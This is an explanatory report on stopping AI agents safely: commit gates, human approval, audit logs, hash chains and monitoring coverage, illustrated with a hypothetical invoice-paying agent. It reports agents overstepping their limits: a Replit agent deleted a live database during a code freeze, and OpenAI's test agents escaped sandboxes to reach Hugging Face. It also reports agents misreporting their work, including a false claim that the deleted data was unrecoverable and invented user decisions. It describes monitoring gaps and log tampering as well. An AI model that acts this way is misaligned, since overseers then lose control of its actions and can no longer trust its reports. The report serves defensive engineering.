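The time staging adds depends on what is measured. Atomix adds about seven microseconds per step, which is negligible next to a model call. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon shortens tasks by 24.6% to 27.9%, but this excludes the wait for approval. With that wait included and every request approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. When Cordon rejected the risky effects, the average fell to 23.64 seconds, because many tasks ended early.

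### Limits of a plain tool call

Even a well-built gate depends on what the tools behind it can do. Trofimov and Novikov describe eight ways an agent's effects can end up inconsistent even though each call seemed to work. They also compare these anomalies with the protections claimed for several systems, but they did not test those claims.

| Anomaly | What it could mean for the invoice agent | Which of the three systems address it |
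|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The bank's reply is lost, and the agent pays again | Atomix and Cordon, partly |
| Missing effect | The reply is lost, and the agent closes an invoice that nobody has paid | None |
| Orphaned compensation | The reply is lost, and the agent requests a refund of a payment that never left | Atomix and Cordon, partly |
| Residue | The company abandons an order, but its deposit stays with the supplier | Atomix and Cordon; RAC partly |
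| Premature effect | The confirmation goes out before the clerk has decided, and the clerk says no | Atomix; Cordon partly |
| Contaminated effect | An e-mail promises a delivery slot that another part of the task has since cancelled | Atomix |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same supplier's account number, and the last one to write wins | Atomix, partly |
| Phantom compensation | The company withdraws an order, but the supplier has already shipped the goods | None |

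Trofimov and Novikov argue that four of the underlying problems have no general solution when a tool only accepts a request and returns an answer.

**Unknown outcomes.** If the reply is lost and the tool offers no way to learn what happened, the agent can't finish the task without risking an error. Even abandoning the task is risky, because the payment may have gone through. Waiting avoids the risk but leaves the task unfinished. The bank can solve this by accepting idempotency keys or letting the company look up a payment.

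When two irreversible effects conflict and their order matters, the wrong order generally cannot be repaired afterwards. Some component has to order them beforehand, as Atomix's frontiers do for agents that share an installation.

**Outside reactions.** Withdrawing a message doesn't reverse what a supplier has already done in response to it. The company can control only when the supplier first sees the message.

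A gate also can't ensure that several irreversible effects at different companies either all happen or none do. That would require each company's system to offer two steps, one that guarantees the effect can be carried out and one that carries it out. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't offer this. Atomix therefore releases such effects one after another, and if a later one keeps failing, it records which ones went out. The designer of the invoice agent can likewise choose a good order of release but can't eliminate the time between the payment and the e-mail.

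Designers also cannot rely on tools being labelled with their effects. Only 12.9% of the tools that Trofimov and Novikov surveyed had a meaningful label for whether they could destroy something. The company therefore has to classify most tools itself. It also has to test the classifications before relying on them, given Atomix's results with a misclassified e-mail.

### When the next step needs the real result

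Staging works badly when the agent can't continue without an answer from outside. If an invoice lacks a tax number, the agent has to e-mail the supplier to ask for it, and the supplier can't reply while the gate holds the e-mail. Trofimov and Novikov give the similar example of an agent that negotiates for its user and learns the other side's reaction only by making an offer.

A designer has several ways around this:

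- Split the task. The question to the supplier commits as its own small group, with its own checks, and the payment belongs to a later group. A halt may then find that the question has gone out, but the payment is still staged.
- Request a quote. For an invoice in dollars, the bank may give an exchange rate without making a payment, so the gate can check the cost in euros first.
- Use a hold that expires. A reservation that lapses after a day needs no cancellation if the company halts the agent. It works like a lease, except that the other company enforces it.
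- Fill in details at release. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the model can leave a blank, and ordinary code can add the number once the payment has gone through.

Even with these measures, an agent can lose work. If it carries on after the message "payment queued" and the gate then refuses the payment, the work it has since done on that invoice may be useless. The longer the agent continues on staged results, the more work it can lose, which is another reason to keep groups small.

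### Human approval as a gate

A commit gate can require a person's approval, among other checks. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, reports that records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The agent said that nobody could restore them, which was false. One missing control, according to the slides, was human review of the exact change before it ran.

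The slides recommend that people approve an exact effect and never a goal. "Pay this month's invoices" leaves the agent to choose the amounts and accounts afterwards. An approval for invoice 1042 could instead fix five things:

| What the approval fixes | For invoice 1042 | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 900 euros for invoice 1042 | The amount or the invoice number changes |
| Target | Supplier 88's registered account | The account number changes |
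| Identity | The clerk who approved and the agent that asked | Another agent presents it, or the clerk loses the authority to approve |
| Time | Fifteen minutes, for one use | The time runs out or the gate has used it |
| Preconditions | The invoice is unpaid and the supplier is on the register | Either of these stops being true |

To enforce this, the gate computes a digest, a short code derived from the exact payment, and stores it with the clerk's decision. Any change to the payment produces a different digest. Just before release, the gate computes the digest again and checks the other conditions. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request for the clerk. If no clerk is available, the gate holds the payment, because the lack of a reply must never count as approval.

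The fifteen-minute limit on approvals in this example comes from the slides, and it would conflict with a one-hour hold. If the clerk approved each payment when the agent staged it, every approval would lapse before release. The gate should therefore request approval at the end of the hold, when the clerk can also consider anything the company has learned in the meantime.

**Approval fatigue.** With the 200-euro limit described earlier, the clerk receives 25 requests an hour, or 1,000 in a forty-hour week, and starts approving them without reading them. If one of the 1,000 is a forgery, approving everything is still right 999 times, so the clerk gets little feedback to encourage careful reading.

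The tests of these systems don't measure how quickly this happens. Chen and colleagues counted 45 approval requests over 45 tasks when Cordon's policy was to approve everything, and the average task took 5.8 seconds longer. But the experiment used set policies to approve or reject requests, so it measured the delay, not people's attention. The tests of Progent simulated a careless user who approved every change, so they also don't show how many forged invoices a tired clerk would catch.

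The proposed remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. The UT Austin slides match the control to the consequences of the effect:

| Effect | Default control |
|---|---|
| Reading data, or editing a private copy | None beyond limited credentials |
| Creating a shared draft | Notify someone |
| Sending an e-mail, publishing grades or deploying software | A person approves the exact effect |
| Deleting data or replacing a master key | Two people approve, or someone uses a closely logged emergency procedure |

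A company can also group requests without making them vague. At the end of the hold, the clerk could see one list of forty payments, with unusual ones, such as a first payment to a new account, at the top. Each payment should have its own digest, so that if one amount changes after the clerk has approved the list, only that payment needs a new decision. Chen and colleagues suggest reusing approvals within a limited scope, but they leave this for future work.

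Grouping could make the problem worse if the clerk scrolls to the bottom and approves everything. The company can check for this by occasionally adding forged test invoices that the gate will never release, and counting how often the clerk rejects them. If the clerk misses most of them, the approvals offer little protection, and the company should rely on stricter limits or a longer hold.

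## Logs that can support and prove a halt

After an operator halts the invoice agent, anyone who wants to know what it had done and whether it stopped has to rely on logs, the records that programs write as they work. A company needs logs to decide whether to order a halt, to find what is still running, and to prove later that nothing ran after the halt.

An operator deciding whether to halt an agent needs log entries within seconds but can tolerate gaps, since one clearly forged payment is reason enough to stop. Finding what is still running requires a complete list of unfinished actions and sub-agents. Proving that the agent halted can wait until the next day, but one missing entry may ruin the proof.

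| Field | Example | Deciding to stop | Finding what still runs | Proving that nothing ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and parent | Invoice agent, started by the clerk | Which agent to stop | Which sub-agents to stop with it | Whose actions the proof covers |
| Task | The folder for 12 March | Whether the action fits the task | Which queued jobs belong to it | Which work the proof covers |
| Proposed action | Pay 900 euros to supplier 88 for invoice 1042 | Whether the payment looks wrong | What to look up at the bank | What to match with the bank's record |
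| Authorisation decision | Allowed | Whether refusals are piling up | Which actions may have gone out | Whether the gateway refused everything after the order |
| Policy version | 31 | Whether the rules allowed too much | Which gateways still use old rules | When "deny everything" took effect |
| Time | 13:59:58 | How fast the damage is growing | How long an action has been open | Whether anything began after the limit |
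| Observed effect | The bank's reference, or nothing yet | Whether money has moved | Which actions have no known outcome | Whether the bank's record agrees |

Designers can easily leave the details of a proposed action out of a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields, but not the recipient or other values that determine the action's effect. Nobody could match an entry that reads only "payment requested" with a line on a bank statement.

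### Recording the intention first

Databases use a technique called write-ahead logging, in which a program records what it is about to do before it does it. The invoice company's gateway could handle a payment this way:

1. It checks the payment against the policy.
2. It writes an intention to the log, with the idempotency key, the amount and the account, and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
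3. It checks the stop flag once more.
4. It sends the payment.
5. It writes the result when the bank replies.

If the gateway crashes between steps 4 and 5, the log contains an intention without a result. A crash just before step 4 leaves the same trace, although no payment went out. An intention without a result therefore means that the payment may have gone out, and someone has to check. If the gateway wrote its only entry after the bank replied, a crash could leave a payment with no trace, and nobody would know to check it.

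The extra check in step 3 matters because a busy disk might take half a second to save the intention. Without the check, a stop order that arrived during that half-second would be too late to stop this payment. In a design with a commit gate, the outbox already holds the payment's details, so the intention can be just a mark that release has begun.

### Reconciling one interrupted payment

Suppose the operator orders a stop at 14:00:00 and the gateway crashes a few seconds later. Its last three entries are:

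| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:59:58 | Intention: pay 900 euros to supplier 88, key 1042 |
| 2 | 14:00:01 | Stop flag set; policy 32, "deny everything", in force |
| 3 | 14:00:03 | Refused: pay 400 euros to supplier 12, key 1043 |

Ordinary code searches the log for intentions without a result and finds only key 1042. It then queries the bank about that key. The halt may have revoked the agent's bank credential, so this code needs a separate one that can read the account but not make payments.

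| What the bank's record shows | What it means | What the code adds to the log |
|---|---|---|
| 900 euros to supplier 88 | The payment went out | "Paid", with the bank's reference |
| A rejected request | No money moved | "Failed" |
| No trace of the key | The request never arrived, or the bank hasn't processed it yet | "Still unknown, ask again later" |
| A different amount or account | Something changed the payment after the gateway approved it | "Mismatch", and a person investigates |

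A request sent just before a crash may be waiting in the bank's queue even if the bank finds no trace of it, so the code should check again after the bank's next processing run before it lets anyone repeat the payment. It should record the result as a new entry and leave entry 1 unchanged, so that an investigator can see what the company knew at 14:00 and what it learned afterwards.

The code must also look for an intention matching each payment that the bank received under the agent's key. A payment without one either bypassed the gateway, perhaps through a forgotten tool, or came from someone else using the key. If the company checked only its own open intentions, it would never discover payments made this way despite the halt. As Zhao explains, auditors similarly distinguish occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the books contain every event.

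### Who wrote the record

The agent could also report on the payment, and may explain why it chose that supplier, but its report needs to be checked. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported their success in 1.8% of them. The rate is approximate because a language model judged the sessions. In one session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent then wrote a file attributing a dozen product decisions to the user.

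The harness's own record is better, because conventional code writes it, but it can have gaps too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but were missing tool calls the model had made.

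Even close reading often misses tampering. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. Of the three models tested, the one with the fewest false alarms spotted 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, spotted 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

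A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. The researchers' sandbox kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and a program checked each record against the other. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the program flagged 64 of 66 alterations and none of the 84 unaltered records. The test covered only coding tasks in that sandbox, but the principle also applies to a company that has a gateway and a bank.

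| Who writes the record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and harness | The model's output and stated reasons | Whatever the harness omits, and whether the effect happened |
| Gateway | Each request, the decision and the time | Payments that bypass the gateway, and what the bank did |
| Bank | Which payments arrived and which moved money | Who approved them, and which agent sent them if several share a key |

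The bank supplies an effect receipt, which is the receiving system's record that it has carried out the effect. "900 euros booked, key 1042" is an effect receipt, but "Request accepted" isn't, because the bank may still reject the payment an hour later. The gateway should fetch receipts directly from the bank, since a receipt that passes through the harness is only as reliable as the harness.

Approvals need an independent record too. In a teaching example constructed by Zhao, an agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window before the agent sent an e-mail, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting one. The log entry shows only that someone clicked, or that the agent's software recorded a click. At the invoice company, the commit gate itself should therefore record the clerk's decision.

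### Hash chains

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever administers the storage may be able to change old entries anyway, so many designs add a hash chain to make changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from data, like the digest that ties an approval to an exact payment. In the design described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both its content and that previous hash. The first entry uses the fixed word GENESIS in place of a previous hash.

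If the three entries above were the whole log, the chain might look like this, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention: pay 900 euros, key 1042 | GENESIS | 5d0e |
| 2 | Stop flag set | 5d0e | b72a |
| 3 | Refused: pay 400 euros, key 1043 | b72a | 19f4 |

Suppose someone changes 900 to 90 in entry 1. Its hash becomes, say, c3e8, which no longer matches the 5d0e stored in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later entry, which would also change the final hash. An auditor who had received the original final hash, 19f4, at 14:05 would notice.

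Removing entries from the end is easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. After a halt, the last entries matter most, so the company has to keep the latest hash somewhere the log's administrator can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation server for agents with a function that returns this hash, and suggests saving the hash in write-once storage or a transparency log. Otherwise, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

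A hash chain can't reveal that an event was never logged, or show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness's record and then made the harness falsify that record. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

### Proving that nothing ran

A log written only by the company can't prove a halt on its own, because an action missing from the log may still have happened. Suppose that in one case the agent pays nobody after the stop, while in another a forgotten tool pays a supplier at 14:20 and no program logs it. The company's log is identical in both cases, including its hashes, so any rule for reading it that gives the correct verdict of "nothing ran" in the first case will give the same, incorrect verdict in the second. Zhao proves more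 generally that records written only by the party under audit can't establish that every action complied with a policy.

A log with no entries after a stop doesn't prove that the agent halted, because a broken logging program also writes nothing. The gateway can avoid this ambiguity by writing an entry every minute with the total number of payments released so far.

To make a claim checkable, Zhao recommends fixing four things before anyone looks at the records. "Our kill switch worked" fixes none of them. A better version for the invoice agent would be:

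| Element | For this halt |
|---|---|
| Policy | No payment begins more than ten seconds after a stop order |
| Scope | Payments under the agent's bank key, from 14:00:10 on 12 March until the restart at 9:30 the next day |
| Records and their writers | The stop order and refusals (gateway); all requests received under that key (bank) |
| Decision rule | One payment that began in this period contradicts the claim. A complete list from the bank with no such payment supports it. Otherwise the claim is undecidable |

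Showing that a halt worked takes much more evidence than showing that it failed. One payment is enough to show that it failed, even if half the log is missing. To show that it worked, the company needs a complete record from every route by which an effect in E could have left. The bank can supply that record for payments and a mail server can supply it for e-mails, but there may be no outside record of a file changed on the agent's own computer.

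Sharing a key can make a halt impossible to prove. If the payroll department also uses the agent's bank key and a payment appears at 16:00, the bank's record doesn't show who sent it, so the claim that the agent halted can't be proved or disproved. The company should also regularly measure how far off the bank's clock is and allow for the error. If the clock runs three seconds fast, a payment that reached the bank at 14:00:08 is recorded at 14:00:11 and seems to break the ten-second limit.

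The law requires less than this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. According to Zhao, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A company might therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to prove that its agent stopped.

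### Praxa

Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, describes a harness called Praxa that keeps the proposal, the effect and the evidence apart. An action moves through separate states:

- Proposed: a model or program has asked for it.
- Admitted or denied: fixed rules have checked identity, scope, approval, budget and whether anyone has revoked the permission.
- Dispatched: a broker, the component that holds the credentials, has sent it.
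- Verified, failed or uncertain: this depends on what the outside system's own records show.

An action that times out after dispatch is uncertain until Praxa has read the outside system's state by a route that doesn't just repeat the reply to the original request. For example, the interrupted payment for invoice 1042 would be uncertain when the gateway crashed and become verified once the bank confirmed it.

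These states would be useful after a stop order, because the operator could discard everything that Praxa had only proposed or admitted and would need to look up only what it had dispatched without verifying the outcome.

The tests provide much weaker support. Creadore, who developed Praxa, reports that it passed all 1,027 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and all 89 tests in an environment like the one it runs in. The tests covered about 68% of the program's statements. The detailed results and the code that exercises authority are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

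Creadore also ran an agent on twelve Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each with added planning, self-checking and recovery, and three times each without. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts in each setup, but used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens with the added features. The test did not measure whether the agent's records were accurate.

In another test, which was closer to an interrupted payment, the software crashed just after committing an action and recovered in all 18 cases. But so did the older version it was compared with, and the crashes took place in a simulation. Creadore had planned trials that would be much more informative, with false acknowledgements and permissions revoked at awkward moments, but had not run any of them. Separating the states is a good idea, but nobody yet knows how well Praxa keeps them separate under attack.

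### When logging fails

If the disk fills up or the log server goes down, the gateway can't log payments before making them. It can keep paying without a record, or refuse payments until the log works again. If it keeps paying, investigators may later be unable to explain some payments, and an attacker who can disable the log can act unseen. If it refuses, the log becomes a point of failure, and anyone who can fill the disk can stop the company from paying its suppliers.

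Whether an agent continues when the log is unavailable can depend on the effect of its actions. An agent that only reads invoices can reasonably continue for a while. Payments should stop, because they are hard to recover and the gateway needs the logged intention to recognise an interrupted payment. Stop orders should be exempt from the logging requirement. If the gateway had to log an order before obeying it, a full disk would prevent a halt when something was already wrong. The gateway should set the halt flag first and write the log entry when it can.

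A local copy makes refusals rarer. Suppose the central log server is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the gateway writes entries to its own disk first and has up to two hours to send them on, shorter outages don't interrupt payments. But until the entries are sent, someone who controls the gateway's computer could rewrite them, so the company shouldn't allow days of delay.

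### Storage and privacy

The records needed for reconciliation are small. At 50 invoices an hour, an eight-hour day brings 400 invoices. If each leads to three effects, and each effect needs two entries of one kilobyte, the day's log takes

400 × 3 × 2 × 1 kB = 2.4 MB

Full model inputs take far more space. With up to 20 requests per invoice and perhaps 200 kilobytes per request, they could reach

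400 × 20 × 200 kB = 1.6 GB

a day, more than 600 times as much. The company can afford to keep the small log for years and the full inputs for a few months, as long as a stop order suspends deletion of both.

Logs also collect names, account numbers and the contents of e-mails. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed for the decision. Privacy rules may require the company to erase personal data, but nobody may alter the chain. *aiAuthZ* meets both requirements by computing the chain from digests of the content and storing the encrypted content separately. After the retention period, the software erases the content and logs the erasure, and the chain still verifies. Someone could recover a short item, such as an account number, by computing the digest of every possible value. A designer can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each digest and erasing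 that value along with the content.

### Recorded but not monitored

A log entry can lead to a stop only if a person or program examines it in time, and much recorded activity may never be examined. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, studied OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July 2026, in an exercise for the evaluation group METR. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system could monitor 75% to 94% of internal agent activity by GPT-5.5 and models at least as strong. The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI has since expanded the system, and Business Today reports that it now covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

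Few companies publish such figures. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that they report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, and also how many simulated attacks reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard what a monitor has flagged. These losses multiply. If a monitor covers 85% of activity, flags 90% of the serious faults it examines, and its filters pass on 80% of those flags, then a person sees only

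0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 61%

of serious faults. Even a prompt review doesn't guarantee a prompt stop: in OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for hours. For the other 39%, a company depends on controls that work without anyone reading the log, such as the invoice agent's hourly limit on payments.

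## The cost of building controls in and of adding them later

An hourly limit on payments works even when nobody reads the log. The invoice company can install the limit before its agent makes a first payment, or wait until the agent has proved useful and then retrofit it, along with the gateway, the separate keys and the staging. Nowaczyk, who wants such controls in the first diagram, would advise against waiting. The usual argument is that a retrofit adds four jobs: finding every path by which the agent can already act, splitting the credentials it shares, rewriting tools so that a gate can hold back their effects, and stopping the work in the meantime.

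### Four reasons a retrofit might cost more

The designer of a new system knows every path to the bank because there is only one. After two years of use there may be others, such as a script that a programmer wrote to clear a backlog, or a monthly job that pays the office rent with the agent's key. Khan's network restriction would expose these paths by making them fail, but each failure would be a missed payment, so the company would probably log the bypasses for a while before blocking them. A month of logs would include the rent payment but might not include the annual insurance premium. This part of the argument seems right, and finding the other paths gets harder as more people work on the system.

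Suppose an agent's harness has shared a bank key with the payroll department for two years. The company can request a second key for the agent without changing anything in payroll, but copies of the old key may remain in the harness's configuration or saved state. While the old key works, revoking the new one doesn't guarantee that the agent will halt. The company therefore has to replace the old key too and update every program that uses it, preferably when no payroll run is due.

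Rewriting the tools is probably the weakest of the four reasons. Atomix needed about 17 lines of code per tool, and that code is much the same whether it is written in the first week or the third year. It is harder to deal with other software that has come to depend on immediate results. If the accounting program requires a bank reference within a minute of each approval, a one-hour hold will break it.

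Whether work has to stop depends mostly on why the company is retrofitting. In a planned retrofit, it can move ten suppliers to the new gateway, watch for a week and then move the rest. If a thief has been steering the agent, it has to stop first. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to pay an invoice by hand. The agent's 400 invoices a day would then take

400 × 10 / 60 ≈ 67 hours

which is a full day's work for more than eight clerks.

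### OpenAI's rebuilding after July 2026

OpenAI has described in some detail how an incident forced it to add controls later. In July 2026, agents it was testing for hacking skills reached Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access but could get software packages from an internal service that fetched them from outside. OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show which design assumptions failed.

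| What the design assumed | Why it failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| A workload without direct internet access is isolated | The package service had its own connection, which agents could use indirectly | It removed the service from the sandboxes and added independent layers of network control |
| Agents in separate runs stay separate | They could all leave messages in the same service, and many runs shared one credential | It removed the shared credential, and later the service |
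| The supporting software is sound | It had flaws that nobody knew about | It began building isolation meant to hold when one layer fails, and automated attacks to test it |
| Internal tests need fewer safeguards than products | The monitors that could have raised an alarm were not running on these tests | It extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |

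In Anderson's terms, the package service broke complete mediation because it offered a way around the network restriction. The missing monitors are a different kind of failure, because OpenAI already used them elsewhere and needed to extend their coverage rather than redesign anything.

OpenAI's first repair closed particular holes in its package service but left the service between the sandboxes and the internet. Early in July, before OpenAI knew about any intrusion at Hugging Face, heavy agent activity brought the service down. Staff found signs that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths they knew to be vulnerable. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

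The second response, from 20 July, was much broader. OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, required a stronger sandbox for every workload in that environment and at first allowed no outbound network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model family involved. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

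It took nine days to be reasonably sure that one family of models had stopped. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a tool that could halt evaluations across the company by type of workload or agent, and Control Room arrived in November. OpenAI now also wants clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation, but the person on call had advised that there was no need to stop it.

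### What the rebuilding cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays as of 18 August. After the initial pause, the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. A significant number of workloads for Astra, an upcoming model, were also still paused until they met the new security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

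OpenAI said that meeting the new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. It did not publish how much money or how many working hours this took, so outsiders cannot compare the total with what the same controls would have needed at the start.

The two-week pause is also an imperfect measure of the retrofit, because some of the delay would presumably have occurred even if the sandboxes had held. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had separately found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and its own rules required it to pause development at that point.

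OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference compute, the overhead would be about 10% of all its inference compute.

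Little of this 20% comes from retrofitting, because the monitors would have used about as much computing power if OpenAI had installed them a year earlier. The expense of acting late comes from the stoppage, the review of existing workloads and the rebuilding of systems already in use.

In September, another agent got out through the gap in DNS filtering. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days, and had teams of agents attack its research environments. After July it had cut back the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI therefore decided to train its frontier models without any internet access until it has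 adequate safeguards.

This is good evidence that the remaining paths are hard to find, even for a company that has just spent two months looking. It is weaker evidence for building controls in early, because a new environment could easily contain the same kinds of weakness. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these included unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services. OpenAI said its tests found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the July work had probably achieved something.

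### A quicker repair at Replit

Replit began adding controls within days of an agent on its platform deleting SaaStr's live database during a code freeze in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on X that Replit had started rolling out an automatic separation between development and production databases. It was also working on staging environments, where users can try out a change before it goes live, and on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change code.

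Separating the databases addresses the fault directly, because an agent with credentials only for the development copy can't delete live data, whether or not it follows a freeze. The planning mode improves on the freeze, provided that the software withholds the editing tools instead of relying on an instruction not to use them.

Replit supplies both its customers' databases and the software the agent uses to reach them, so it could change the connection in one place. OpenAI had many research teams with different workloads, each of which needed its own review. The invoice company is somewhere between the two, because it can move its agent's tools behind a gateway by itself but needs the bank's help to separate the keys. Masad gave no figure for the cost, and Replit may have done some of the work before the deletion.

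### Boehm's curve and the 171 projects

Engineers who recommend early controls often cite the general rule that software faults cost more to fix the later someone finds them. The best-known source, Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), estimated that on large projects an error in the requirements could cost about a hundred times as much to correct after delivery as at the start. The increase was much smaller on small projects.

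*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined records from 171 software projects and found that delayed issues did not consistently take longer to fix. The teams followed a disciplined development method and logged their time, so the records are unusually good, but the teams may not be typical. The result doesn't show that delay is always harmless, but a budget for an agent shouldn't assume that a late fix costs a hundred times as much as an early one.

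The finding of Menzies and colleagues counts against a general rule about delay, but neither it nor Boehm's curve shows whether architectural changes are an exception, because a defect is usually smaller than a missing control. If a programmer forgot to wrap the payment tool, the repair takes a few lines whenever someone notices, while moving twenty agents behind a common gateway changes how all of them reach the outside world. The hours a developer spends on a defect also leave out most of what OpenAI had to do, such as pausing training runs and reviewing every workload.

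### Switches added from outside

The timing of controls would matter much less if a company could buy a stop function and attach it to a finished agent. SoundGate shows that this is partly possible, since it repaired the stop functions of existing frameworks from outside. In IT Brew's article on kill switches, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests an even simpler retrofit, in which a company lists all its agents, divides them into small groups, gives each workload an identity and uses its cloud provider's existing controls to limit or revoke access.

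Security companies now sell products for halting agents. CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its system for monitoring agents inside companies. An authorised administrator can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen group of computers and cut off its access to the company's network. The system logs each action.

CrowdStrike's switch currently covers less than its name implies. It works at the company's gateway and is due to work "soon" on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs. The gateway carries traffic between agents and their models, so stopping an agent there presumably has the same limits as stopping it at the inference service. CrowdStrike criticises rival products that watch only the network, because the agent acts on the endpoint and may run a local model that never uses the network. Some of that criticism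 applies to its own switch until the endpoint version arrives. Cutting the invoice agent's network access could still block new payments, but not those already in the bank's queue.

According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream's switch revokes a single agent's entitlements and leaves the other agents running, and an administrator can reverse the action. This is close to what the earlier sections recommend, but it works without side effects only if the agent already has its own entitlements. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk or shares payroll's bank key, JetStream's customer still has to separate the accounts and keys, which is a costly part of any retrofit.

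CrowdStrike and JetStream both profit if customers believe that a switch can be added at any time. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called helping agents work safely a "massive market opportunity", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. JetStream's chief executive says that only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale and blames a lack of trust and control, which his product is meant to supply. Neither CrowdStrike's announcement nor the report on JetStream gives a halt latency or any test results. A buyer should ask for both, and for a list of the effects that the stop covers.

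Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, raises a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Parnes argues that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. This fits the September incident at OpenAI reasonably well, because confusion about whether to stop the run lasted much longer than any switch would have taken. The objection also favours designing controls in early, because when twenty agents use one account, the log may not show which of them sent a payment, and a switch bought in later can't recover information that was never recorded.

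### Garman's case for limits before brakes

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued in November 2026 that kill switches get too much attention. Drivers rely mainly on the ordinary brakes and steering and use the emergency brake as a last resort, he wrote in a post quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. For agents, this means limits that hold whatever the model does. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also wants developers to stress-test these controls and monitor agents continuously.

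Garman has a commercial interest too. AWS sells the infrastructure on which companies would build such limits, and the post appeared days before AWS's annual conference, as TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) notes.

The invoice agent's figures mostly support him. A limit of 60 payments an hour would have prevented at least 336 payments, while a perfect switch would have prevented only seven. Limits help most before anyone detects the problem, when a switch has no effect.

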